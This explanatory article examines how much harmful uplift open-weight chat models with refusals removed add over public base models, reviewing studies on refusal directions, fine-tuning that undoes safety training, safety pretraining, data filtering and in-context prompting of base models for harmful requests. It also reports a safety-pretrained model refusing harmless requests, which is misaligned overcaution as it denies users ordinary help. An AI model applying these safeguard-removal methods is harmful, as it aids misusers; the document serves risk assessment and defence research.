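# How much harmful uplift stripped chat models add over pretrained base models

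## Base models, chat models and the question of what stripping adds

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some developers keep their models on their own servers. Others publish open weights, meaning the model's parameters, which anyone can then download, run and modify. Developers usually train their chat models to refuse harmful requests, but that training is stored in the parameters, so anyone who has them can undo it. OpenAI wrote in *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune its two open-weight models to get past the refusals, and that after release the company could neither add protections nor take the weights back.

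Many developers also publish the base model, which is the same network before it was trained to refuse or to act as an assistant. Where the base model is public, misusers can already get a model without refusal training. But it is awkward to use, and the chat model has learned a good deal besides refusing. How much misusers gain by stripping the refusals from a chat model therefore depends on how useful the rest of that later training is to them.

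### How developers make a model

In the first stage, pretraining, a developer gathers trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) from web pages, books, papers and code, and adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that came next. Training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all the tokens in the text, a formula that includes no user or request. The model learns facts, grammar, programming languages and styles of explanation because they help to predict text.

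Several developers now add a further stage, midtraining, before they call a base model finished. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final tuning, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than the final tuning, with a larger share of code, mathematics and instruction-style text. The training objective stays the same, as *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out. Developers may adjust the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and may alter the network's architecture so that it can handle longer texts. They also change the data, often by adding instructions with answers. In the studies the survey reviews, making about 1% of the training samples instruction data significantly reduced the amount of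 instruction tuning models later needed.

The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of training for its Olmo 3 family of models, so the sequence can be followed in detail. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtrained on 100 billion, and then used another 50 or 100 billion to teach the model to handle long documents. The midtraining data included instructions with answers and "thinking traces", which are step-by-step reasoning written by other models. For the same total number of tokens, the mix with this material did better on every base-model measure than the mix without it. They left out the special markers that separate a user's message from an assistant's, because test models that had seen them during midtraining printed them constantly, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to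 0.

So a base model from 2025 or 2026 may be more than a raw predictor of web text. It may have been trained on many requests followed by good answers. Whether it has also learned to refuse some requests is a separate question. It has not had post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant.

The basic recipe for post-training dates from InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of its GPT-3 model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from the observation that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

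- Contractors wrote model answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts. The step is now called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning.
- Contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer.
- The team then used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, adjusting the model so that its outputs earned higher scores from the reward model.

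Developers have since varied the training steps. For the Olmo 3 chat models, Ettinger and colleagues used instruction tuning, then trained the models directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. They also applied reinforcement learning to the base model without the other steps, so the order is a convention that an outsider with the base weights can depart from.

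Refusal training is usually part of post-training, not necessarily a separate stage. OpenAI used deliberative alignment to train the gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of content and resist jailbreaks. The same post-training included reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics and science problems, which taught the models to write out their reasoning before answering, and training in the use of a web browser, a Python interpreter and developer-defined functions. OpenAI had also filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data, and stripping refusals does not restore it.

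Post-training takes less time than training the base model. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors, including about 47 days to produce the finished base model. Ettinger and colleagues spent the remaining nine or so on post-training, running each stage several times to find good settings.

### The models under comparison

Five kinds of model recur in the debate, and they differ in which of these stages they have been through.

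| Model | Training behind it | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Pretraining, often with midtraining and long-document training | No refusal training |
| Tuned base model | A base model that a third party has trained to follow instructions | The third party taught none |
| Chat model | A base model plus the developer's own post-training, refusal training included | Refuses harmful requests |
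| Stripped model | A chat model whose refusals someone with the weights has removed | Few or none |
| Older unaligned model | An earlier public model, such as GPT-J (2021) or the first LLaMA (2023) | No effective refusal training |

Developers also make helpful-only models, assistant versions that never learned to refuse, and keep them mostly for testing.

Comparing a stripped model with its own base model measures the effect of all post-training except the refusals. Comparing it with a tuned base model, which can also follow instructions, measures the difference between the developer's post-training and what a third party achieved with less data and money. An older unaligned model also differs in its pretraining, so comparing a stripped model with it mixes progress in the field with the effect of any one training stage.

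Post-training changes how a model responds even to a harmless request, such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", one of the sample prompts that Ouyang and colleagues give. A chat model returns five ideas, probably numbered, and stops. A base model treats the same line as the opening of a document. It might continue with a second sentence in the same voice ("I have been an accountant for eleven years"), with another exercise, as if from a worksheet, or with a list, since the web has plenty of those too. If it does write a list, it may not stop after five. The user can make a suitable answer more likely with in-context examples, which are sample questions and answers placed before the real question so that the model continues the pattern.

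Ouyang and colleagues measured how much that helps. Their contractors preferred the output of the largest InstructGPT model to that of plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given in-context examples. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. GPT-3 could do many of the same tasks but needed more careful prompting. These figures measure which answers people liked better on ordinary customer requests, not whether a person could complete a difficult task with them. They also come from a 2020 base model, and a recent one trained on instructions during midtraining should start closer to its chat version.

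### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they use a model, compared with a stated alternative:

uplift of model M over alternative A = P(success with M) − P(success with A)

Uplift is always relative to an alternative, which is easy to forget. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice has a 4% chance of success with a search engine and textbooks, 6% with a base model, 13% with a tuned base model and 15% with a stripped chat model. The stripped model then gives an uplift of 11 percentage points over the search engine and textbooks, 9 over the base model and 2 over the tuned base model. Uplift also depends on the user, because an expert may do well with a base model that a novice can't use effectively.

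Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. It depends on the uplift each person gets, the number of people who try, and the damage a success would do. A release that barely improves anyone's chances could still add risk if its convenience leads many more people to try.

OpenAI assessed both the absolute and the marginal risk of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models. It trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that this version did not reach the "High" capability level in OpenAI's own risk framework. It also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model, without modification, nearly matched the version trained for harm. The second conclusion rests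 on a comparison with other developers' models, and a different baseline could have led to a different answer.

Three positions on stripping follow from different views of what the alternative is and what a misuser lacks.

Stripping the refusals from a chat model adds little harmful uplift where the base model is public. The dangerous knowledge came from pretraining, so the base model already has it, and a misuser can get at it with in-context examples or a modest amount of tuning. Using a stripped chat model only saves them some of that effort.

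People who think stripping adds a great deal point to novices. Someone without training in the subject may not know how to prompt a base model, cannot tell a correct answer from a fluent one, and is unlikely to train a model themselves. Stripping gives them a chat model that already answers plain questions, stays on topic, works through problems and uses tools.

Others argue that the release of the base model is the risk to assess. Once the weights are public, anyone with the skill can train the model to follow instructions without training it to refuse, whatever the developer did to its own chat version. On this view, an assessment should be done before publication and should cover what other people could turn the base model into.

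### Which developers publish base models

The first and third positions assume a public base model, but many leading open-weight releases don't have one. OpenAI, for example, published gpt-oss only as finished reasoning models. Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, a newsletter post from the day of the release, expressed regret on researchers' behalf that there were no base models, but argued that the marginal risks of open text models had turned out less extreme than many had feared. A misuser therefore has to choose between stripping gpt-oss and starting from another developer's base model.

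By contrast, the Chinese developer DeepSeek offers both a base and a post-trained version of each V4 preview model for download, according to its model card. The preview, which SiliconANGLE (2026) covered on April 24, 2026, came in two sizes, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek pretrained both sizes on more than 32 trillion tokens. It then used instruction data and reinforcement learning to tune separate specialist models for different fields, and trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists had learned.

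Both versions are public and DeepSeek tested both, so the card allows a rough check of how much the finished model's knowledge was already in the base model. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, the larger base model scored 55.2 with 25 in-context examples. The finished model scored 45.0 when it answered without extended reasoning and 57.9 at its highest reasoning effort. The scoring methods differ, so a gap of two or three points means little, but most of what the finished model can recall seems to be in the base model already. Drawing it out took in-context examples, which DeepSeek used in 20 of the 24 tests it ran on its base models. For tasks in which a model works through many steps with tools, DeepSeek reported scores for the finished models only.

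Alibaba has released base models for some of its Qwen models but not others. Academic researchers rely heavily on the small ones, but Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model. Moonshot AI explains in the model card for *Kimi K2 Base* that it compared its model with the older Qwen2.5-72B because the base of the largest Qwen 3 model was not open at the time. An assessor therefore has to check each Qwen release separately, and the same applies to Z.ai's GLM, Xiaomi's MiMo and the models of the French company Mistral.

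Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published a base model for Kimi K2, but its collection page for the successor, *Kimi K2.5*, lists the finished model and a paper and no base version. The company made K2.5 by continuing to pretrain the K2 base model on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, according to the card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The nearest public base model is therefore K2's, which lacks that extra pretraining. If it were compared with a stripped K2.5, gains from the additional data would be mistaken for gains from post-training.

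Moonshot followed with Kimi K3, publishing the weights on July 27, 2026, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, introduces a single model built for long tasks with tools. An overview of the release by Diogenes / Oratis, *Kimi K3*, updated two days later, mentions the weights and six engineering repositories but no base model. This omission is weaker evidence than a statement from Moonshot would be. If there is no K3 base model, anyone who wants a Kimi base model still has to go back to K2.

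## Whether base models are really without safeguards

The argument that stripping adds little depends on the public base model answering the requests its chat version refuses. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), a study of chat models that much later work builds on, states as fact that base models do not refuse harmful requests. Other tests found that they sometimes do, depending on the model and the prompt. Some research groups have also tried to build safeguards into pretraining, so that the released base model has them too.

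### Refusals without refusal training

In September 2024, interpretability researchers tested whether base models refuse harmful requests, using Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Meta's first LLaMA (7 billion). They gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both kinds refused only about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent.

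The group also looked for the cause inside the networks. As a model reads a request, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, the activations. In chat models, one direction in the space of these numbers largely controls refusal. To find it, researchers average the activations over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, and subtract:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

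Adding the direction r to a model's activations makes the model refuse more, and removing their component along r makes it refuse less. If a direction computed from a chat model has the same effects in the base model, the two models share at least part of the mechanism. This was true of Qwen and Gemma, where adding the direction raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests above 88% and removing it eliminated most of these refusals. In both, chat training seemed to have strengthened something that pretraining had already produced.

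The first LLaMA was different. It refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt sentences, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Adding the chat model's direction still made the base model refuse more, but removing that direction did not make it refuse less. Meta had collected LLaMA's web data before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the model could hardly have learned ChatGPT's style of refusing from its pretraining text, though the later models may well have. The researchers could not rule out the simpler explanation that LLaMA was a weaker model and sometimes just repeated the instruction.

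Other researchers objected that Qwen and Gemma were hardly plain base models. Alibaba trained Qwen2 partly on instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. It may have done something similar for the previous generation, Qwen 1.5, which handled the chat format without any adaptation. Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to make unsafe output less likely. Both would be reasons to expect refusals, but they don't explain why LLaMA also refused.

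A better test uses a model whose training text is public. EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the Pile, an open dataset. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers, and it often wrote nonsense. When the prompt began with two sentences introducing a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused 100%. Many of those refusals were statements that it did not understand or did not know how, which are common on the web and have nothing to do with ethics. A base model's refusal rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and the 48% average should not be read as a fixed property of base models.

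*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) repeated the comparison on a newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The base version refused 21% of harmful requests and Meta's chat version refused 98%. The study also tested the reverse transfer, applying the base model's refusal direction to the chat model, and found little effect. Removing the chat model's own direction cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%. Tests on Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 gave the same result.

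The two sets of experiments are compatible if pretraining teaches a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and post-training then attaches a much stronger refusal to that distinction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* supports the claim about pretraining. It found that base models' activations align with the chat model's refusal direction on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, even though the study assumed that base models don't refuse.

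*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reported figures for base models some months before the September experiment, but it counted harmful answers, not refusals. The researchers gave the models 330 harmful requests from a test set called HEx-PHI, and GPT-4 judged the output. The base version of Llama 2 7B produced harmful output for 68.6% of the requests and the base version of the first Gemma 7B for 85.4%, compared with 0% and 2.1% for the chat versions. The remaining base-model answers may not all have been refusals, since a muddled or irrelevant answer is also harmless.

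When Qi and colleagues then made the base models start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful output fell to 2.1% for Llama 2 and 1.0% for Gemma. Pretraining had evidently taught both models how a refusal continues, and chat training mainly had to make the opening more likely. The next-token probabilities of base and chat models differed most at the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much less after that. Such a change is easy to reverse, as six training steps on a set of 100 harmful examples raised the harmful answer rate of Llama 2's chat version from 1.5% to 87.9%.

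In both Llama tests, the stripped chat model refused less, or answered harmfully more often, than the base model it came from. Llama 3.1 refused 21% of harmful requests as a base model and 1% as a chat model after researchers removed its refusal direction. Llama 2 produced harmful output 68.6% of the time as a base model and 87.9% as a stripped chat model. Fewer refusals are therefore part of what a misuser gains from stripping, compared with a plainly prompted base model. That gain is limited. The stripped Llama 3.1 attempts 99 of every 100 requests and the base model 79, a difference of about a quarter, leaving aside the quality of the answers. Given how far two sentences moved Pythia's rate, a misuser can probably close much of this gap by changing the prompt, for example by adding in-context examples.

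### Teaching a tendency to refuse during pretraining

The refusals in these base models were accidents of the training text. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to produce them deliberately, in a model with 1.7 billion parameters called SafeLM. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and treated it according to the score:

- They rewrote texts with scores of 1 to 3 so that the new version explained the context and the risks.
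- They turned texts with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and gives reasons.
- They turned those dialogues into educational articles about ethics.
- They scattered a special warning marker through harmful passages, so that the model would learn to associate the marker with such text.

The marker also allows a text generation method called SafeBeam. At each step, the program looks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker.

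The study's headline result is a fall in the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, from 38.8% to 8.4%. Maini and colleagues measured this on fine-tuned models rather than base models. They first trained the models to follow instructions, with refusal examples in the mix, and then tuned them again on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, because even harmless tuning tends to weaken refusals. The lower figure also depends on SafeBeam. The rates at each stage, in percent, were as follows (the body of the paper gives 8.3 where the abstract gives 8.4):

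| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| After instruction and refusal tuning | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| After further tuning on mathematics | 38.8 | 23.0 | 8.3 |

For open-weight models, the middle column matters most, because people who run a model on their own computer choose how it generates text, and someone misusing it has no reason to choose SafeBeam. Without SafeBeam, safety pretraining cut the base model's rate by about a third, from 44.1% to 28.8%. The base-model row used a different kind of prompt, in which harmful requests were reworded as the start of a text to be continued. It is therefore safer to compare figures across a row than down a column.

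Maini and colleagues also added the measures one at a time and checked the attack success rate after the mathematics tuning. Training only on the safest text, score 0, raised the rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding the rewritten texts lowered it to 33.6%, the refusal dialogues to 25.1%, and the ethics articles to 23.0%. Their explanation is that a model never trained on harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

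In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to break the refusals of two of these models after instruction tuning. One was a standard model, and the other had been trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the standard one to fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples, and it was considerably more vulnerable to in-context examples. The models are small, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that large ones would behave the same way. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that safety pretraining changes how a model is inclined to respond but leaves it able to respond otherwise.

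*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports stronger effects on base models from pretraining with regular safety reflections. On the text-completion prompts that Maini and colleagues had released, the attack success rate fell from 9.89% for the unprotected base model to 2.92%, and to 1.01% with a variant of the method. Maini and colleagues' unprotected model started at 44.1%, so the absolute rates are of little use for comparing the studies. These base-model figures also come from fixed prompts, with no attempt to remove the safeguard by fine-tuning.

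The same paper gives examples of SafeLM refusing harmless requests. The model declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was inappropriate, and to design a diaper advertisement on the grounds that the product was for children. Maini and colleagues had tested 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and found no such problem. A developer who wants outsiders to build on its base model would have to take these refusals seriously, since they make the model less useful for ordinary tasks.

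*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies how inclined a model is to behave well before post-training. Adding synthetic documents to an ordinary training mix improved those inclinations, and post-training improved them further, with only a marginal effect on general ability. The method needs no new algorithm, so developers could adopt it fairly easily. But it too shapes inclinations, which further training can change.

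### Leaving knowledge out

A developer can also keep dangerous information out of the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in the main experiment of *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They did no instruction tuning, so these are base models, although about a fifth of the last 50 billion tokens was instruction-style data.

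To build the filter, the researchers compiled 6,178 specialist terms from research papers on subjects related to biological threats, and flagged any document containing at least two of them. The strong filter deleted every flagged document, removing 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final training phase. A weaker version passed the flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier model, which let nearly half of them through. On a labelled test set, the word list caught 98% of the relevant papers, but also many harmless ones. Even the version of the filtering that used the most compute added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

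O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology and laboratory techniques that stand in for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original set right, so they removed the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. The unfiltered model scored 43.0% on these and the strongly filtered one 35.4%, while guessing gives 25%. In a harder version, the model does not see the choices side by side, and the researchers check which answer it assigns the highest probability. The scores on this version were 36.3% and 24.4%, so the filtered model did no better than chance. Filtering lowered the average score on four tests of general ability only slightly, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

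The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the papers behind the benchmark. This ran for up to 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two processors. They report that the filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best post-training methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text that contained no biology quickly undid the post-training protection but did not change the filtered models' scores.

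Filtering for toxicity did little for Maini and colleagues' models, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a developer can remove most of their sources. A model doesn't need particular facts to be rude or go along with a request, and it can relearn these behaviors from a few examples. This hypothesis fits the results so far, but nobody has tested it on a large model.

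For the comparison between base and stripped models, it helps to split the chance of a useful answer in two:

P(useful answer) = P(model attempts an answer) × P(answer is right, given an attempt)

Refusals lower the first factor, whether the model learned them in pretraining or in post-training. The information is still in the weights, and a different prompt or a little tuning can bring it out. Stripping raises the first factor without teaching the model new facts. Missing knowledge lowers the second factor for the base model and for every chat model made from it, with or without refusals, unless the developer puts the knowledge back during later training.

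Measurements support the idea that the two kinds of model share their factual knowledge. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* located where Llama 3.1 and a Mistral model store particular facts, and found nearly the same places before and after post-training. When the researchers copied the base model's internal representation of a fact into the post-trained model, it almost always worked there, though post-training had also developed some new representations. The benchmark scores that O'Brien and colleagues collected for other developers' models also support this. On the 868 biology questions, the base version of OLMo 2 7B scored 58.3% and its chat version 56.5%. For Gemma 3 4B, the scores were 52.4% and 53.7%. These questions test only recall, on which the chat models had almost no advantage.

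Filtering the training data therefore reduces the harmful uplift a misuser can get from both the base model and the stripped chat model. This can make a release safer even if the gap between the two models stays the same.

The protection is limited because a misuser can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions and gave the models, with each one, the abstract of a biology paper that contained the answer. The filtered models then did well. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

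O'Brien and colleagues add that a model that depends on a search tool probably offers little uplift, since the person could use the same tool directly. This argument is more convincing for experts than for novices, who may need the model to explain the papers. If the misuser's task becomes working through many documents, the chat model's training in following instructions should matter more, so filtering could then widen the gap between a stripped model and its base.

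The resistance to fine-tuning is also easy to overstate, because someone who can run 100 training steps can usually run several thousand, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. They expect finding good training data to be harder. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to create, and they cover only harmless stand-ins for the dangerous subjects.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is less encouraging. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which mainly studies how dangerous the model could become after further training, reports that OpenAI cut several biology-related pretraining datasets by about half. To see whether this made a difference, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not reduced in the same way. They gave o4-mini the same training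 against refusals, so that refusals would not distort the scores. If the missing data mattered, gpt-oss should have fallen behind on biology, but it did not.

This contradicts *Deep Ignorance* less directly than it may seem to. A model that reads about a subject half as often may still learn it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly every document their list could identify. The comparison with o4-mini also tested only the halving, not OpenAI's separate filter for hazardous biosecurity material, and the two OpenAI models may differ in other ways that hide an effect. On the other hand, gpt-oss is far larger and more capable than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and results from models with 6.9 billion parameters may not carry over to it. Wallace and colleagues draw the mildly reassuring inference that if halving the biology data made so little difference, an adversary may not gain much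 quickly by training gpt-oss on more of it.

An outsider usually can't tell which of these cases a given base model resembles. By August 2025, when O'Brien and colleagues wrote, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but none had disclosed precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

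## Making a base model follow harmful requests

Even if a developer has left dangerous knowledge in the training data, a misuser with only the base model still has to extract it in a usable form. A plain request often fails, whether or not the model refuses. The misuser can instead put examples in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, or change the weights with light instruction tuning. Both take some effort, as does stripping a chat model.

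### Why a plain request often fails

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* that base models tend to respond to a direct request by repeating the question, adding background to it, writing further questions, or answering in a way that people don't find useful. Some answers are very simple, and some only state that the model doesn't know.

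Most of these failures happen because the base model continues the request as a document instead of answering it. According to *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), instruction tuning should teach the model to act on the request and show it what a good response looks like.

Instruction tuning trains p(y | x), the probability of a response y given a request x. Training on responses alone trains only p(y), which describes what responses look like in general. If pretraining has already taught a model how answers relate to requests, a misuser only has to teach it p(y), which takes little effort. If models learn that relation mostly in post-training, a chat model gives the misuser a much bigger advantage over a base model.

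How badly a base model fails also depends on the test. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, gave 805 ordinary requests to four base models from Meta, Google and Mistral. Human raters found 94% to 99% of the answers unacceptable. But the prompts apparently used chat markers that the models had no reason to recognize. The raters' guidelines also classed repeated text and unrelated content as unacceptable, so a good answer could fail if the model went on to invent another question. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) found that a base model could follow instructions without any examples, given suitable text-generation settings.

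### The most direct comparison

Wang and colleagues tested whether in-context examples could make base models as useful to a misuser as chat models that someone had tuned for harm. They collected 240 harmful requests, 30 in each of eight categories: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, fraud, physical harm, pornography, privacy and economic harm. The base models were Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and two Chinese models, Baichuan 2 and InternLM, with 7 billion each. The team compared five set-ups:

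- The base model received the request alone, with labels to show where the question ended and the answer should begin.
- The base model received URIAL, a fixed prompt from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) that makes base models behave like helpful and safe assistants. One of its examples is a refusal.
- The base model received plain examples of answered requests, with answers written by an early OpenAI model.
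- The base model received examples that the researchers had written by hand to draw out fuller harmful answers.
- The chat version, after fine-tuning with a published stripping method called Shadow Alignment, received the request alone.

GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Relevance meant how well the answer did what the user wanted, and a refusal scored 1. The others were clarity, factual accuracy, depth (how much evidence the answer gave) and technical detail. The researchers told GPT-4 not to mark an answer down for being illegal or unethical, and averaged the results of three runs. For the largest model, the scores were as follows:

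| Llama 2 70B | Relevance | Clarity | Accuracy | Depth | Detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, asked directly | 3.55 | 4.01 | 3.86 | 2.21 | 2.02 | 3.13 |
| Base model with URIAL | 1.22 | 4.99 | 4.99 | 3.77 | 1.49 | 3.29 |
| Base model with plain examples | 4.72 | 4.30 | 4.47 | 2.50 | 2.55 | 3.71 |
| Base model with handwritten examples | 4.22 | 4.97 | 4.85 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 4.20 |
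| Fine-tuned chat model, asked directly | 3.14 | 4.86 | 4.79 | 3.44 | 2.28 | 3.70 |

The results for the other models were similar. With handwritten examples, the base models averaged between 3.80 and 4.30, higher than in any other set-up. The fine-tuned chat models averaged between 2.96 and 3.93, and the base models averaged between 2.24 and 3.13 when asked directly. Wang and colleagues conclude that base models can produce output as risky as that of models tuned for malicious purposes, and that almost anyone could get them to do so. They still want developers to keep publishing base models, because companies and researchers depend on them, but they call for defenses against this kind of prompt.

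The experiment gives good evidence that in-context examples help a lot. Handwritten examples raised all five of Llama 2 70B's scores, with the largest gains in depth (1.44 points) and detail (1.28 points). So a base model's poor answers to requests without examples are a bad guide to what a misuser could get from it.

### Does a prompted base model match a stripped chat model?

The evidence for this part of the conclusion is weaker. One problem is that a polite refusal can raise the average score by being clear, accurate and well argued. With URIAL, Llama 2 70B scored only 1.22 on relevance, meaning it refused or missed the point almost every time. Its average was still 3.29, higher than the 3.13 for the same model asked directly, although the directly asked model did far more of what the user wanted. The researchers also tried the handwritten examples in Chinese, German and French, and took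 average scores above 3 as evidence that the method works across languages, but Llama 2 70B with URIAL also averaged above 3 when it almost never did what was asked.

A better measure averages only relevance and detail, the two qualities on which refusals scored badly. By this measure, the base Llama 2 70B scores 3.8 with handwritten examples, 3.6 with plain examples, 2.8 when asked directly and 1.4 with URIAL. Even by this measure, the fine-tuned chat model scores 2.7, slightly below the base model when asked directly.

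That result is odd for a model with its refusals removed. Like the refusing base model, it scored high on clarity and accuracy and low on relevance, though the pattern was less extreme. The fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models' relevance scores also fell with size, from 3.92 at 7 billion parameters to 3.28 at 13 billion and 3.14 at 70 billion, most likely because the larger models still refused many of the requests.

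Other researchers removed the refusals from the same chat models much more completely. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) cites Shadow Alignment as getting harmful answers from the 13-billion-parameter model 99.5% of the time. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) used a different dataset and reports that the largest model then refused only 5 of 520 harmful requests. The tests differ, and relevance scores fall for off-topic answers as well as refusals. Still, Wang and colleagues seem to have compared well-prompted base models with chat models they had only partly stripped.

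The prompts also differed, because the base models received examples of the kind of answer the researchers wanted and the chat models received none. A stripped chat model can learn from examples in its prompt too, so it would probably have scored higher if given them. The researchers didn't test this, so their results can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompt.

The prompt seems to have mattered a great deal. With plain examples, the base model scored below the fine-tuned chat model in three of the five pairs, level with it for Llama 2 70B, and above it only for InternLM. When the researchers simplified their own handwritten examples, the average for Llama 2 7B fell from 4.30 to 3.75, below the chat model's 3.93. This makes it harder to accept that almost anyone could get the best results, at least if they had to write the examples themselves, though copying a prompt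 takes much less skill.

A misuser will use whatever works, so an assessor would want to compare the best set-up for a base model with the best set-up for a stripped chat model. Giving the models different prompts would be fair if each had received the best one available, but Wang and colleagues put considerable effort into the base model's set-up and little into the stripped chat model's.

The scores are also weak evidence of whether the answers would work. The researchers revised GPT-4's scoring instructions until people approved of 87.5% of its explanations, but a person can find an explanation sensible without knowing whether a piece of malware runs. Nobody attempted a task using the answers, so the scores can't be converted into an estimate of uplift.

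Another reason for doubt is that model size barely affected the scores. With handwritten examples, Llama 2 averaged 4.30 at 7 billion parameters and 4.20 at 70 billion, and its accuracy scores were 4.70 and 4.85. Wang and colleagues infer that the risk doesn't vary much with size. But the larger model does far better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so GPT-4 was probably judging mainly whether an answer looked complete. That may be most of what a misuser needs for spam or insults, but in a technical task with many steps, a single error can spoil an answer that looks complete.

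### Follow-up questions and newer models

Wang and colleagues scored single answers to single requests. Real users ask follow-up questions, and research on harmless requests suggests that base models handle these less well. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reported that Mistral 7B with in-context examples scored 4.63, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own tuned version. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* tried the same prompt on more models, from Llama 2 7B to the base version of GPT-4, in a test with two-turn conversations. On the first turn, the base models came close to the developers' tuned versions, but only Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, both of which the earlier paper had included, matched them. On the second turn, the base models did significantly worse.

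The researchers suspect this happened because the prompt contained no example of a longer conversation. If so, a better prompt may help, and *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* suggests adding the earlier conversation to the prompt as another example. For now, the weakness matters most for novices, who are more likely to need an instruction explained or a mistake corrected than experts, who may only want one missing piece of information.

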